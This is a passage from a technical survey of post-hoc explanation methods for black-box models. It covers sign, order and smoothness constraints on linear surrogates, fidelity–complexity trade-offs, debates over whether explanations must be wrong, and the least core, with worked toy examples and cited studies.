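With enough samples, the non-negativity constraint is unnecessary for a monotone black box. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) points out that LIME's regression with equal sample weights recovers the Banzhaf value, which is the average change in output when a feature joins each possible set of the others. If the black box is monotone, none of those changes is negative, so the average can't be either. If the constraint binds in such a fit to all the masks, the black box is therefore not monotone on them, contrary to the analyst's premise.

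The constraint is useful when the masks are few. Take Model 1 with a third feature that it ignores, and query only four of the eight masks:

| Mask | Black box | Unconstrained surrogate | Non-negative surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The unconstrained weights are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. They fit the samples perfectly (R² = 1) but give weight to a feature that the black box never uses. The non-negative weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their R² is 0.67 both on these samples and across all eight masks, whereas the R² of the unconstrained weights drops to 0.33 across all eight. The sign constraint is correct for this black box, so imposing it makes up for the four masks that were not queried.

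The best evidence that a black box is monotone is that its builders made it monotone by design. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes this from training with a penalty on violations, which enforces monotonicity only on inputs like those in the dataset. The surrogate uses perturbed inputs, which are often unlike anything in the dataset, so a model trained with a penalty may still violate monotonicity on them.

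One way to guarantee monotonicity is to use a network that takes minima and maxima of several linear functions with non-negative weights. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) discusses this kind of network as a surrogate for functions inside an optimisation problem, not as an explanation. The network can represent functions that a single linear function cannot, such as Model 1, which is exactly min(z₁, z₂). But fitting it is no longer a convex problem, and according to the paper, gradient-based training is difficult because almost every input affects only one of the linear pieces.

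If a classifier is known to be monotone, its predictions can also be explained without weights. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that finds a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the others take. A linear surrogate with non-negative weights offers no such guarantee. In the paper's example, a student with 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and no optional project has a predicted grade of A. The algorithm lets one mark at a time range from 0 to 10 and queries the classifier at both ends. With the quiz at 0 the grade falls to C, so the quiz stays in the explanation, as does the exam. Varying homework or the project leaves the grade at A at both ends, and therefore everywhere in between because the classifier is monotone, so both are dropped. Two queries per feature are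 enough to establish that the quiz and exam marks guarantee the A.

### When the sign is only an expectation

Constraining an explanation to agree with textbooks is risky because the black box may do something else. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict whether bladder cancer would return in 435 trial patients. Clinicians expect more advanced disease to mean a higher risk. But when the researchers worsened only the carcinoma in situ entry in each patient's record by one step, the predicted risk fell in 90.2% of cases. When they did the same for tumour stage, it fell in 74.3%.

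The trees had fitted the data correctly. The cancer came back in 45.1% of patients at the lowest stage and in 28.4% at the next, probably because doctors treated the sicker patients more aggressively. A surrogate with non-negative weights would tend to give these features a weight of zero. The hospital would then conclude that stage plays no part in the prediction, when the model actually predicted a lower risk of recurrence for the higher of the two stages.

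Abbas and colleagues put the constraint on the model instead. This removed every reversal by construction and barely changed the model's accuracy in ranking patients (an AUC of 0.723, against 0.718 before). However, it did so by removing almost all of the features' influence rather than by reversing their direction, and carcinoma in situ became the least important of 18 predictors. A weight near zero would correctly describe that feature's role, because the model itself has changed.

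The test that Abbas and colleagues used needs only queries, so anyone can run it on a black box before deciding on a sign constraint. A second check is to fit the model once with each sign and compare the results. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) did this with credit models and found that constraints with the wrong sign consistently reduced performance more than those with the right sign, often ten times as much or more. The same comparison works for surrogates. On Model 2, requiring w₂ ≤ 0 doesn't worsen the fit, while requiring w₂ ≥ 0 worsens it by 0.09.

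### A required order

Analysts may also know which of two features should matter more. The constraint w₁ ≥ w₂ is linear too, so the problem stays convex.

Model 2 already satisfies this order, so we reverse it and require w₂ ≥ w₁. The nearest permitted point is (0.05, 0.05), the average of the two unconstrained weights. The error is 0.245 and R² is 0.02, so the surrogate describes the black box hardly better than a constant would. The linear program gives the same weights. The surrogate's poor fit is easy to miss because, with an intercept of 0.5, it outputs exactly the right values with neither feature (0.5) and with both (0.6). Somebody who checks it only at the baseline and at the input being explained will find no error.

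In *An Ordered Lasso and Sparse Time-lagged Regression*, Suo and Tibshirani (2014) tested an order constraint in ordinary regression, assuming that recent measurements matter more than old ones. In simulations where this was true, with four predictors at five past time points, the ordered fit had a mean squared error of 4.08, against 6.11 for the lasso. When they scrambled the true coefficients in a larger simulation, the lasso did better.

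A correct belief about the order of the features' effects may not hold for the weights. Chen's example is a default model in which a payment more than two months late always counts for more than one that is one to two months late. Let the risk be min(0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂, 0.3), where x₁ is the number of payments more than two months late, x₂ is the number one to two months late, and both are zero at the baseline. For an applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, the risk is 0.2 with the first feature alone, 0.3 with the second alone and 0.3 with both. Least squares over the four masks gives weights of 0.1 and 0.2, so w₁ ≥ w₂ fails even though the rule holds everywhere in the black box. This happens because a mask removes all four of the less late payments at once, and together they add more to the risk than the single later payment does.

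Dividing each weight by the number of payments fixes this case (0.1 against 0.05 per payment) but not every case. For an applicant with six very late payments and one less late one, the weights are 0.25 and 0.05, or about 0.042 and 0.05 per payment. This happens because most of the six add nothing once the risk reaches its 0.3 ceiling. With two features these weights are also the Shapley values, and Chen proves in general that Shapley values with a fixed baseline can break this kind of order, while Integrated Gradients preserves it on average. An analyst who forces the order onto the weights would be changing a fit that was already accurate.

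### Order by size

Often the analyst only wants one feature to have a larger effect than another, whatever the signs of their weights. The constraint for this, |w₂| ≥ |w₁|, isn't convex, because it permits (1, 1) and (1, −1) but not (1, 0), the point halfway between them. On Model 2 it produces two local minima, and a downhill search can end at either. One is (0.35, −0.35), with an error of 0.005, and the other is (0.05, 0.05), with an error of 0.245.

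If we fix the signs first, the absolute values become linear. With w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≤ 0, the constraint becomes −w₂ ≥ w₁, and the only minimum is the good one. *Lasso for hierarchical polynomial models* (2020) fixes the signs at those of the least-squares fit. This is quick, but if least squares gets a sign wrong, the method is restricted to a wrong combination of signs. Trying every combination takes 1,024 convex fits for ten features and over a million for twenty.

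Suo and Tibshirani avoid the choice by splitting each weight into a positive part minus a negative part. They require the positive parts and the negative parts each to be in order, and penalise the sum of all the parts. This makes the problem convex but, as they say, only encourages the order. On Model 2 with no penalty, the order constraints have no effect, since 0.4 − 0 and 0.4 − 0.7 satisfy them and give back the original weights. The second weight matches the first in size only when λ reaches 0.1, by which time the penalty has shrunk the weights to 0.25 and −0.25.

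| Constraint on Model 2 | Weights | R² | Multiplier | Surrogate's output with both features (true value 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4, −0.3 | 1 | none | 0.6 |
| No negative weights | 0.4, 0 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| w₂ ≥ w₁ | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Second at least as large in size, signs kept | 0.35, −0.35 | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The last row has a high R² and a low multiplier, but its surrogate is still misleading about the two features' combined effect. Together they raise Model 2's score by 0.1, whereas in the surrogate they cancel exactly.

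### Ranking the perturbations

We can constrain the order of the surrogate's outputs instead of its weights, requiring it to rank the perturbed samples in the same order as the black box. Whenever the black box's output is higher on sample a than on sample b, the surrogate g must satisfy g(a) ≥ g(b) + τ, where τ is a small positive margin. The intercept cancels and the condition is linear in the weights, so the feasible set is convex. This suits users who act on rankings, such as a lender who approves the best hundred applicants.

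*Explainable Ordinal Factorization Model* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the condition to train a readable model on labels with a natural order, such as poor, average and good. The same loss can be used to fit a surrogate to a black box, though the paper doesn't do this. The loss penalises the square of any shortfall from the margin and is convex for a linear surrogate. Penalising the shortfall itself, rather than its square, gives a linear program with one extra unknown per pair. With 5,000 samples there are about 12.5 million pairs, so in practice the analyst has to use a subset of them.

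Model 2's outputs, from lowest to highest, are for the masks "second only", "neither", "both" and "first only". A surrogate reproduces that order if and only if w₁ > −w₂ > 0. From the ranking we can therefore infer both signs and which effect is larger, with no assumption from the analyst. The ranking constrains the amounts very little, since weights of 4 and −3 rank the masks perfectly, and so do 0.11 and −0.1.

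On Model 1, any two positive weights rank the input with both features highest, so the surrogate can meet every ranking condition although it cannot match the outputs. However, a perfect ranking score no longer shows that the features work only in combination. The method fails on a black box that outputs 1 when exactly one feature is present, because ranking "first only" above "neither" requires w₁ > 0, while ranking "second only" above "both" requires w₁ < 0. The infeasible program is still informative, since it proves that no additive surrogate can rank those samples correctly.

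### Keeping neighbouring weights similar

Some features come in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the bytes of a program. The fused lasso limits how much the weights may change along it:

|w₂ − w₁| + |w₃ − w₂| + … + |w_d − w_(d−1)| ≤ S.

Smoothness constraints limit the differences between neighbouring weights, because meaning often belongs to a phrase rather than a single word. They are convex, and capping each difference makes them linear. Total-variation smoothing applies the same idea to images. On Model 2, the two weights differ by 0.7 without the constraint. Capping the difference at S < 0.7 gives weights of 0.05 + S/2 and 0.05 − S/2, so the harmful feature appears helpful for any S under 0.1.

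The best-known explanation method with this constraint is LEMNA. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) built it for security software when recurrent networks were the usual choice for sequences. One of their black boxes read strings of up to 200 bytes and marked where each function in a program starts. The other classified PDF files as malicious or harmless from 135 features.

LEMNA draws 500 perturbations and fits a mixture of six linear regressions, each under the fused-lasso bound. It alternates between assigning samples to regressions and refitting each regression to its samples. Each refit is convex, but the whole problem is not, so the result can depend on the starting guess. LEMNA uses the weights of the regression that fits best around the input as the explanation.

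The surrogate's root mean squared error was between 0.010 and 0.020 on the four function-start classifiers, compared with 0.153 to 0.178 for LIME. On the PDF classifier it was 0.026, compared with 0.118 for LIME. These errors compare the surrogate's output with the classifier's only at the explained inputs, and the (0.05, 0.05) surrogate for Model 2 would have zero error by this measure.

The masking tests are better evidence about the weights. Blanking the five bytes that LEMNA ranked highest left at most 25% of function starts with their original label. Keeping only those five and randomising the rest preserved the label in 85% to 90% of cases. LEMNA beat LIME on all three masking tests in the paper, and on the PDF files LIME did no better than choosing features at random.

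It is unclear how much of this comes from the smoothness constraint. A constraint can only shrink the set of available surrogates, so it cannot improve the fit to the samples. It also cannot express a combination of features. On Model 1, least squares finds equal weights without it. For function starts, S was 0.0001, which taken literally means that no two of the 200 weights in a regression may differ by more than 0.0001. For PDF files, S was 10,000, far too loose to affect weights on the scale of a probability, and LEMNA still had less than a quarter of LIME's error. The gain there must come from the mixture, which had 6 × 135 = 810 weights to fit to 500 samples. Guo and colleagues saw almost no change when they varied the settings a little (four regressions instead of six, or S ten times larger), but they report no run with a single regression or without the bound.

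A mixture of regressions can also fit well without explaining the prediction. For example, two regressions reproduce Model 1 perfectly if one covers the three masks with output 0 and the other covers the mask with both features. The second regression matches the prediction we want to explain, but a single sample cannot determine its weights.

### Weights that several neighbourhoods agree on

Sign constraints require someone to specify the signs. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2023) presents LINEX, which keeps a weight only if its sign is the same across several sets of perturbations. The aim is to give consistent advice to the people affected, since it would make no sense to tell one loan applicant to raise her income and a nearly identical applicant to lower his.

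The method resamples the perturbations into two overlapping sets, called environments. Each environment has its own weights, each at most γ in absolute value. The explanation is the sum of the two sets of weights, and a second bound limits its total size. The method updates each environment's weights in turn, using least squares to fit the sum to that environment's samples while the other's weights stay fixed. Each update is a convex problem, but the process as a whole is a game that settles at an equilibrium rather than the minimisation of a single error.

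Two examples show the effect of the bound when γ = 1. Suppose the best weight for a feature is 0.4 in one environment alone and 0.3 in the other. The first environment's contribution rises until it reaches the bound of 1, and the second's falls to −0.7, so the sum settles at 0.3. If the best weight in the second environment is −0.2 instead, its contribution would have to be −1.2 but can go no lower than −1, so the sum is 0. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that, for two environments, the final weight is whichever of the two is closer to zero if their signs agree, and zero if they disagree. The proof requires that the features are independent and that the bound on the total size is loose enough.

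Bootstrap resampling would not change Model 2's weights, since any set of samples that can separate the effects of the two features gives exactly 0.4 and −0.3. The method sets a weight to zero when the feature's estimated effect changes sign from one sample to the next. Some of these features are noise, but others have a strong effect that depends on the rest of the input, and a reader who sees a zero weight cannot tell which kind of feature it belongs to.

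On the iris dataset, a small table of flower measurements, the results with random perturbations were:

| Method | Average error at the explained input | Average difference between neighbours' weights | Agreement of signs (1 is complete) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.015 | 0.319 | 0.65 |
| LIME averaged over the environments | 0.015 | 0.143 | 0.70 |
| LINEX | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.80 |

Averaging alone accounts for over half of the improvement in stability, and the bounded game adds the rest without reducing fidelity. In some other tests, LINEX was less faithful than rival methods. On images of clothing with realistic perturbations, its average error was 0.100, against 0.001 for MeLIME, a variant of LIME. On a table of medical expenses with neighbours drawn from the training data, it was 0.098, against 0.063 for the rival method MAPLE. Across all five datasets, Dhurandhar and colleagues found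 LINEX significantly better in 21 of 40 comparisons and worse in 5.

They also tried it on a financial institution's fraud detector, which was about 91% accurate. Experts there judged that LINEX's weights made sense, especially in their signs, for 913 of 1,000 invoices. For example, invoices from countries with a low score on a perception index carry more risk, and LINEX usually gave that score a negative weight, while LIME often gave it a positive one. The paper gives no such count for LIME. The experts were also comparing the signs with what they knew about fraud, and an accurate explanation of the bladder cancer model would have failed that kind of comparison. We therefore can't tell from their judgments whether LINEX described the detector or only agreed with the experts. To find out, one could lower the score on each invoice and query the detector again.

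## How much fidelity a simpler explanation costs

The constraints in the last section came from knowledge of the subject. Analysts also constrain surrogates just to keep them readable, for instance by allowing only five features, and this reduces fidelity too. To measure the loss, we set a limit B on complexity and look for the smallest error, E(B), of any surrogate within that limit. The graph of E(B) against B is the fidelity–complexity curve. No surrogate lies below the curve, and for any surrogate above it, there is another that fits better and is at least as simple.

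### Why the curve is convex

The curve never rises, because a larger budget permits every surrogate that a smaller one does. If the error and the complexity are both convex functions of the weights, the curve is convex as well. The average of the best weights for a budget A and the best weights for a budget B has complexity at most (A + B)/2, and its error is at most the average of E(A) and E(B). The best surrogate for the budget (A + B)/2 has no larger an error, so the curve at the midpoint is never above the straight line between the two ends. Each extra unit of complexity therefore improves fidelity by no more than the one before.

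LIME's objective penalises complexity instead of setting a budget for it. The analyst minimises the error plus λ times the complexity, where λ is the penalty rate. On the graph, points with the same total lie on a straight line of slope −λ, and the minimum is where the lowest such line touches the curve. Because the curve is convex, it has a touching line at every budget above zero, so for each such budget there is a λ at which the budget's best surrogate also minimises the total. Any surrogate that minimises the total is also the best for its own complexity, since one with less error and the same complexity would have a lower total. The penalty and the budget therefore trace the same curve, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier on the budget constraint.

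Take Model 2, with |w₁| + |w₂| as the complexity. This is the lasso's measure, often called the l1 norm.

| Budget | Weights | R² | R² after refitting the features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1, 0 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.2, −0.1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3, −0.2 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.4, −0.3 | 1 | 1 |

With an l1 budget of 0.1, R² is only 0.28, because the budget shrinks weights as well as selecting features. Refitting the same single feature, as LIME does, raises R² to 0.64. Reaching 0.64 without a refit requires a budget of about 0.28, at which point the surrogate uses both features, with weights of 0.19 and −0.09.

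### Counting features breaks the link

A reader probably cares more about the number of features than about the sum of their weights. But a limit on the number of features isn't convex, as the first section showed, so the proof above doesn't apply.

This does no harm on Model 2 with four equally weighted masks. The smallest errors with zero, one and two features are 0.25, 0.09 and 0, so the second feature removes less error than the first. But suppose the samples nearly always keep or drop the two features together, with nine samples that keep neither, nine that keep both, one that keeps only the first and one that keeps only the second. The smallest errors are then 0.29, 0.162 and 0, so the second feature added removes more error (0.162) than the first (0.128).

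No penalty of λ per feature selects exactly one feature, because λ would have to be both at most 0.128 and at least 0.162. As λ falls, the explanation jumps from no features to two. A hard limit of one feature gives a one-feature surrogate with a weight of 0.16 and an R² of 0.44. LIME's hard limit can therefore produce explanations that no penalty on the number of features can, although LIME solves the hard-limit problem only approximately.

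The shape of the curve also depends on what counts as a match. Many papers measure fidelity as the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the black box give the same label. Suppose both toy models label an input positive when the score is 0.5 or more. The best attainable values, with equal sample weights, are:

| Features used | Model 1: R² | Model 1: labels matched | Model 2: R² | Model 2: labels matched |
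|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 75% | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 75% | 0.64 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

Adding the first feature to the surrogate does not improve label fidelity for either model. An additive surrogate reproduces all of Model 1's labels but gets every score wrong. A fidelity of 75% is also weak evidence of a good explanation, because a constant surrogate achieves it.

Fidelity also depends on the form of the explanation. No additive surrogate for Model 1 exceeds an R² of 0.67 on these masks, but the rule "1 if both features are present, otherwise 0" is exact and just as short. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) plotted the trade-off for rules of this kind in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*. Their black box was a five-layer neural network that diagnosed depression from the records of about 33,000 people. Their method, MUSE, divides people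 into groups (such as smokers who don't exercise), then gives if-then rules for each group. With an average of 10 conditions per rule, it matched about 80% of the network's labels, while the rival methods needed at least 20 conditions to do the same.

A rule with ten conditions is still hard to read, and the curve that Lakkaraju and colleagues plotted may not be the best attainable. Choosing the rules is NP-hard, so their method, MUSE, uses a local search that guarantees about a fifth of the best possible value of its objective. This guarantee is weak because the objective includes large constants to keep every term positive, and with them almost any short set of rules meets the guarantee.

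### Estimating fidelity with a guarantee

The toy models' masks all fit in a four-row table, but with many features the analyst has to estimate fidelity from a sample of masks. Suppose fidelity is the share of matching labels and the analyst draws masks independently and uniformly. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, about 4,600 masks are enough to estimate that share to within 0.02 with 95% confidence, however many features there are.

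The sample must be new, though, because a surrogate can fit the samples used to build it perfectly and still do badly on others. For example, the R² of the four-mask fit in the last section fell from 1 to 0.33. The analyst also has to state which masks the estimate covers.

*Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) presents CLIME, a tool that lets the user define the region explicitly with logical conditions on the inputs, such as "a student is unmarried and under 35". CLIME samples only inputs that satisfy these conditions. Sampling uniformly from such a region is difficult, so the tool uses samplers built for logic problems. Some are only nearly uniform, and the method accounts for the deviation.

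CLIME defines the true fidelity ρ as the share of inputs in the whole region that the explanation and the black box label the same way. Its estimate of ρ lies between (1 − ε)ρ and (1 + ε)ρ with probability at least 1 − δ, for any ε and δ the user chooses. Because the permitted error is a fraction of ρ, estimating a very low fidelity would take a huge number of samples. CLIME therefore first checks ρ against a threshold and, if ρ is clearly below it, reports failure without working out the exact value. On 150 test problems, it was 7.5 times faster on average than an earlier method that gave the same guarantee but needed the black box written out as a logical formula.

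Shrotri and colleagues then used the estimates to choose regions. They trained random forests to predict whether a bank's clients would take out a term deposit. Average fidelity was 0.90 without constraints and 0.89 when the samples had to be consistent (a client who has never been contacted can't have a date of last contact). Restricting the region to clients who had never been contacted raised average fidelity to 0.98. On census data about incomes, fidelity was 0.68 for men without a degree and 0.98 for the men in that group who had no recorded capital gains or losses.

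These explanations became more faithful without becoming more complex, because they covered fewer people. But the forest may give nearly everyone in a narrow region the same label. A model that always predicts that label would then also score close to 0.98, so its score should be reported alongside the surrogate's.

In *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction*, Li, Cummings and Mintz (2020) fit many local surrogates and choose at most K of them to cover as many data points as possible, requiring each to reach a minimum fidelity. They make this choice with an integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. On health data with several classes, they reached 90% fidelity while covering 40% to 50% of the data, whereas existing methods that covered everything reached 70%. Their explanations were therefore right for roughly 40% of all the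 data and absent for half or more, while those of the existing methods were right for 70%. Their method is still preferable if a wrong explanation does more harm than none.

A fidelity guarantee over a region does not protect against a black box that behaves differently there than on realistic inputs. An owner can build a classifier that decides by race on realistic inputs but switches to a harmless feature when an input looks artificial, as LIME's perturbations often do. In a test on recidivism data, LIME ranked the harmless feature first in all 200 explanations. When CLIME used only samples that differed from real people in at most two features, race ranked first in 60% of cases. When it allowed five or more changes, the harmless feature ranked first almost every time. A surrogate fitted and scored only on artificial inputs could therefore have excellent fidelity and still miss the discrimination.

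### Short lists of features that settle the label

An explanation can list a few features whose values are supposed to determine the label, instead of giving weights. The precision error measures the fidelity lost by keeping the list short. It is the probability that another input with the same values for those features gets a different label.

For the input with both features present and all masks equally likely, Model 1 has a precision error of 3/4 when the list is empty, 1/2 when it contains either feature alone and 0 when it contains both. For Model 2, again with a threshold of 0.5, listing only the first feature gives an error of 0, because the score is 0.9 or 0.6 whenever that feature is present. One feature is therefore enough to explain this label exactly, although an exact additive explanation of Model 2 needs two weights.

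*Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) uses a constraint solver to search for the list of at most k features whose resulting rule gets the fewest samples wrong. Each feature has a yes/no variable for whether it is on the list, and each sample has one for whether the rule gets it wrong. The problem is NP-hard, but solvers can often handle moderate sizes.

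They tested it on neural networks trained on 25 datasets with an average of 60 yes/no features. With k = 5, the precision error was under 20% on 20 datasets and under 10% on nine. On the bank data it was 5%, compared with 49% for Anchors, an established method that builds rules one condition at a time. Some models were hard to explain briefly. On a dataset of primary tumours, the error was 66%, compared with 96% for Anchors.

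Their theorem also prices complexity in queries. If the solver finds the true optimum, then with probability 1 − δ the average precision error is within ε of the smallest error any rule of that size can reach, provided the number of samples is at least

(2/ε²) · (k ln d + ln(2/δ)).

With 60 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1,600 samples for one feature and 4,800 for five. Koriche and colleagues used 1,000 samples, for which the theorem guarantees only ε ≈ 0.22 with five features. The guarantee applies to the average over inputs, so a particular customer's explanation can be much worse. On 16 of the 25 datasets, the average solving time was about 60 seconds, the time limit, so many of the rules found there may not have been optimal.

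The test inputs are a bigger problem, because the experiment split each column into three bins and drew yes/no features at random. If each bin has its own yes/no feature, most draws put a value in several bins at once or in none. For the iris data, which has four measurements, only about 2% of draws would describe a possible flower. The reported errors would then mostly measure how the networks behave on impossible inputs. Conditions like CLIME's would exclude those inputs.

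Koriche and colleagues also tried a faster version that leaves out some of the constraints. On two datasets, its precision sometimes got worse as the budget k grew, while the full version's kept improving. A heuristic's error on the samples can rise with k even though the best attainable error can't.

### Making the black box easier to explain

The owner of a black box can also train it so that simple surrogates fit it better. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for this called ExpO. At each training step, ExpO draws random points around a training example and fits a linear surrogate to the network's outputs at those points by least squares. It then adds the surrogate's error, multiplied by a chosen weight γ, to the training loss. The least-squares solution has an explicit formula, so the training algorithm can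 differentiate through it.

If the truth is not additive, making the network easier to explain makes it less accurate. Suppose the truth is Model 1 and the network can produce any output for each of the four inputs. With γ = 0, the network learns the truth exactly, and the best additive surrogate has a squared error of 0.25. With γ = 1, the best outputs are 0.875 for both features, 0.125 for either alone and −0.125 for neither. The surrogate's error falls to 0.0625, but the network's prediction error rises from 0 to 0.0625.

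On the real datasets, Plumb and colleagues found little sign of such a cost. These are four of their seven regression results:

| Dataset | Prediction error, normal | With ExpO | LIME's error, normal | With ExpO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| Red wine | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.0025 |
| Communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.110 | 0.079 |
| Song release years | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.029 |

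LIME's error here is an average over points about a tenth of a standard deviation from the input. It is almost identical to the error at the input itself, so it mostly measures whether LIME matched the level of the prediction, rather than whether its weights were right. A user study gives better evidence about the weights. Fifty-four participants used explanations to move a predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time. They needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the normal one.

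The networks were small and used tabular data, and the method helps only people who control the training. Still, the results suggest that ordinary training can produce networks that are harder to explain than their accuracy requires.

### Must an explanation be wrong?

Ribeiro and colleagues write that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model, so they ask for fidelity only near the input being explained. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, starts from the same premise but concludes that people should stop explaining black boxes when the stakes are high. She writes that explanations "must be wrong" because a perfectly faithful one would equal the model, and nobody would then need the black box.

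The argument holds for a surrogate meant to replace the whole model. Model 2 is an example, since its exact explanation is a formula with two weights, which anyone could use in place of the model. But an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. The rule that Model 2 gives a positive label whenever the first feature is present has no exceptions, yet it does not reproduce the model's scores. The statement in the last section that a student's quiz and exam marks guarantee an A is also true but incomplete.

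Most surrogates make no such exact claim, but Rudin's second argument applies to them too: an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users don't know when. Several of the fidelities measured above were below 90%. An analyst can check with one query that the surrogate matches the black box on the case at hand, but this check is weak, since even the (0.05, 0.05) surrogate for Model 2 passes it.

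Rudin's third argument is that a surrogate can match the outputs while using different features. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, perhaps in a nonlinear way, and that both are correlated with race. This is a strong objection to surrogates fitted to existing records, including SLISE's. It is weaker against perturbation, because someone who can query the score can change one entry, hold the rest fixed and see whether the score changes. Rudin prefers to call surrogates "summaries of predictions", which is a more accurate name for those fitted to records.

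*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) repeats the objection that post-hoc explanations approximate a system's outputs, not its reasoning, and have no formal connection to the original model. The first claim is right, since two black boxes with identical outputs get identical explanations whatever happens inside them. The second goes too far, because CLIME's guarantee is a formal statement about the model's outputs. Those outputs are what matter to a customer who wants to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision.

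### Is the black box needed at all?

Rudin also makes the empirical claim that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones for structured data with meaningful features, and that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is therefore largely a myth. Her main example is a list of three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms contain at least one error, and explaining the score does not correct these errors.

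*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) cites a later comparison (2023) that supports her. In it, interpretable models predicted reoffending as well as black boxes did. Her main example also concerns predicting reoffending, so the comparison is little evidence about other tabular data.

Simplicity alone is a poor basis for choosing an explanation. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, judge an explanation by adding up the feature effects it reports and measuring how well the total reproduces the black box's outputs on new data. When they deliberately damaged explanations to test other quality measures, the damaged versions scored better than the intact ones on the standard measures of complexity and sparseness.

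Rudin's claim is harder to establish for images and text, where the raw features mean little on their own. Plumb and colleagues found that a network designed to explain itself was much less accurate than theirs on a breast cancer dataset, but this doesn't refute her claim, because another interpretable model might have done better. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies her position to language models. It accepts that explanations made after training can succeed, but argues that ordinary training doesn't guarantee this and that even faithful explanations can be arbitrary. The four tied explanations of Model 1 are a small example of that arbitrariness.

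Defenders mostly accept that surrogates are approximations. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and that doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgment. They cite a study in which radiologists using an AI system and highlighted image regions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the system alone. That comparison adds the radiologists as well as the highlighting, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the highlighting. The analogy with science is better, but it requires users to know roughly where a surrogate fails, as physicists do with a frictionless model. Users can't know this if the surrogate's region and fidelity aren't stated.

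*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) takes up Rudin's call to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions, and considers what an explanation adds about the function beyond the prediction. High fidelity alone doesn't show how much an explanation adds, since a constant function is perfectly faithful wherever the black box's output doesn't change.

The other, practical defence is that many people who need an explanation can't replace the model. Koriche and colleagues note that explanations made by querying a model work even when its owner must keep the internals confidential. A bank can follow Rudin's advice and try an interpretable credit model first, but a refused customer or an outside auditor has to deal with whatever model the bank chose. Rudin recognises that companies selling individual predictions could lose their profits if a simple public model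 did the same job, and she sees no way around this obstacle except through policy.

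## Linear programs built from bounds: the least core and the largest harmless change

Linear programs can also score features by working from bounds, without trying to reproduce the black box's outputs as a surrogate does. The least core divides the prediction among the features so that no group gets much less than it achieves on its own. Maximal invariant perturbation estimates how far all the features can move at once before the predicted class changes, and gives high scores to those that can move only a little.

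### Sharing out the prediction

The least core, like the Shapley value, treats the features as players who divide a payoff. A coalition S is a set of features that the analyst keeps while replacing the others with the baseline. Its value v(S) is the black box's output for the resulting input minus its output for the baseline. In Model 2, the first feature alone has a value of 0.4, the second alone −0.3 and the two together 0.1.

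Each feature i receives a payoff xᵢ. Let N be the set of all n features and x(S) the total payoff of the features in S. The payoffs must add up to v(N), and the underpayment of a coalition is v(S) − x(S). The linear program makes the largest underpayment, ε, as small as possible:

minimise ε subject to x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S.

The smallest possible ε is the least-core value, and the least core is the set of all payoffs that reach it. The linear program has only n + 1 unknowns but 2ⁿ constraints, one per coalition.

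In economics, underpayment matters because a group that could earn more on its own may leave. A pixel can't leave a photograph, so for explanations it is more useful to see what the constraints imply about harmful features. Take any group D and let C be all the other features. Since the payoffs add up to v(N), the constraint for C is the same as

x(D) ≤ v(N) − v(C) + ε.

A group can therefore receive at most what it adds to the score of the rest of the input, plus ε. If adding D to the rest of the input lowers the score by more than ε, D's payoff must be negative.

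The program is closely related to the worst-case fit from the section on errors. The underpayment v(S) − x(S) is the residual of an additive surrogate that matches the black box at the baseline and at the full input, as SHAP's does. But the least core counts a residual only when the surrogate's output is too low, not when it is too high, so the payoffs may reproduce the black box's outputs badly.

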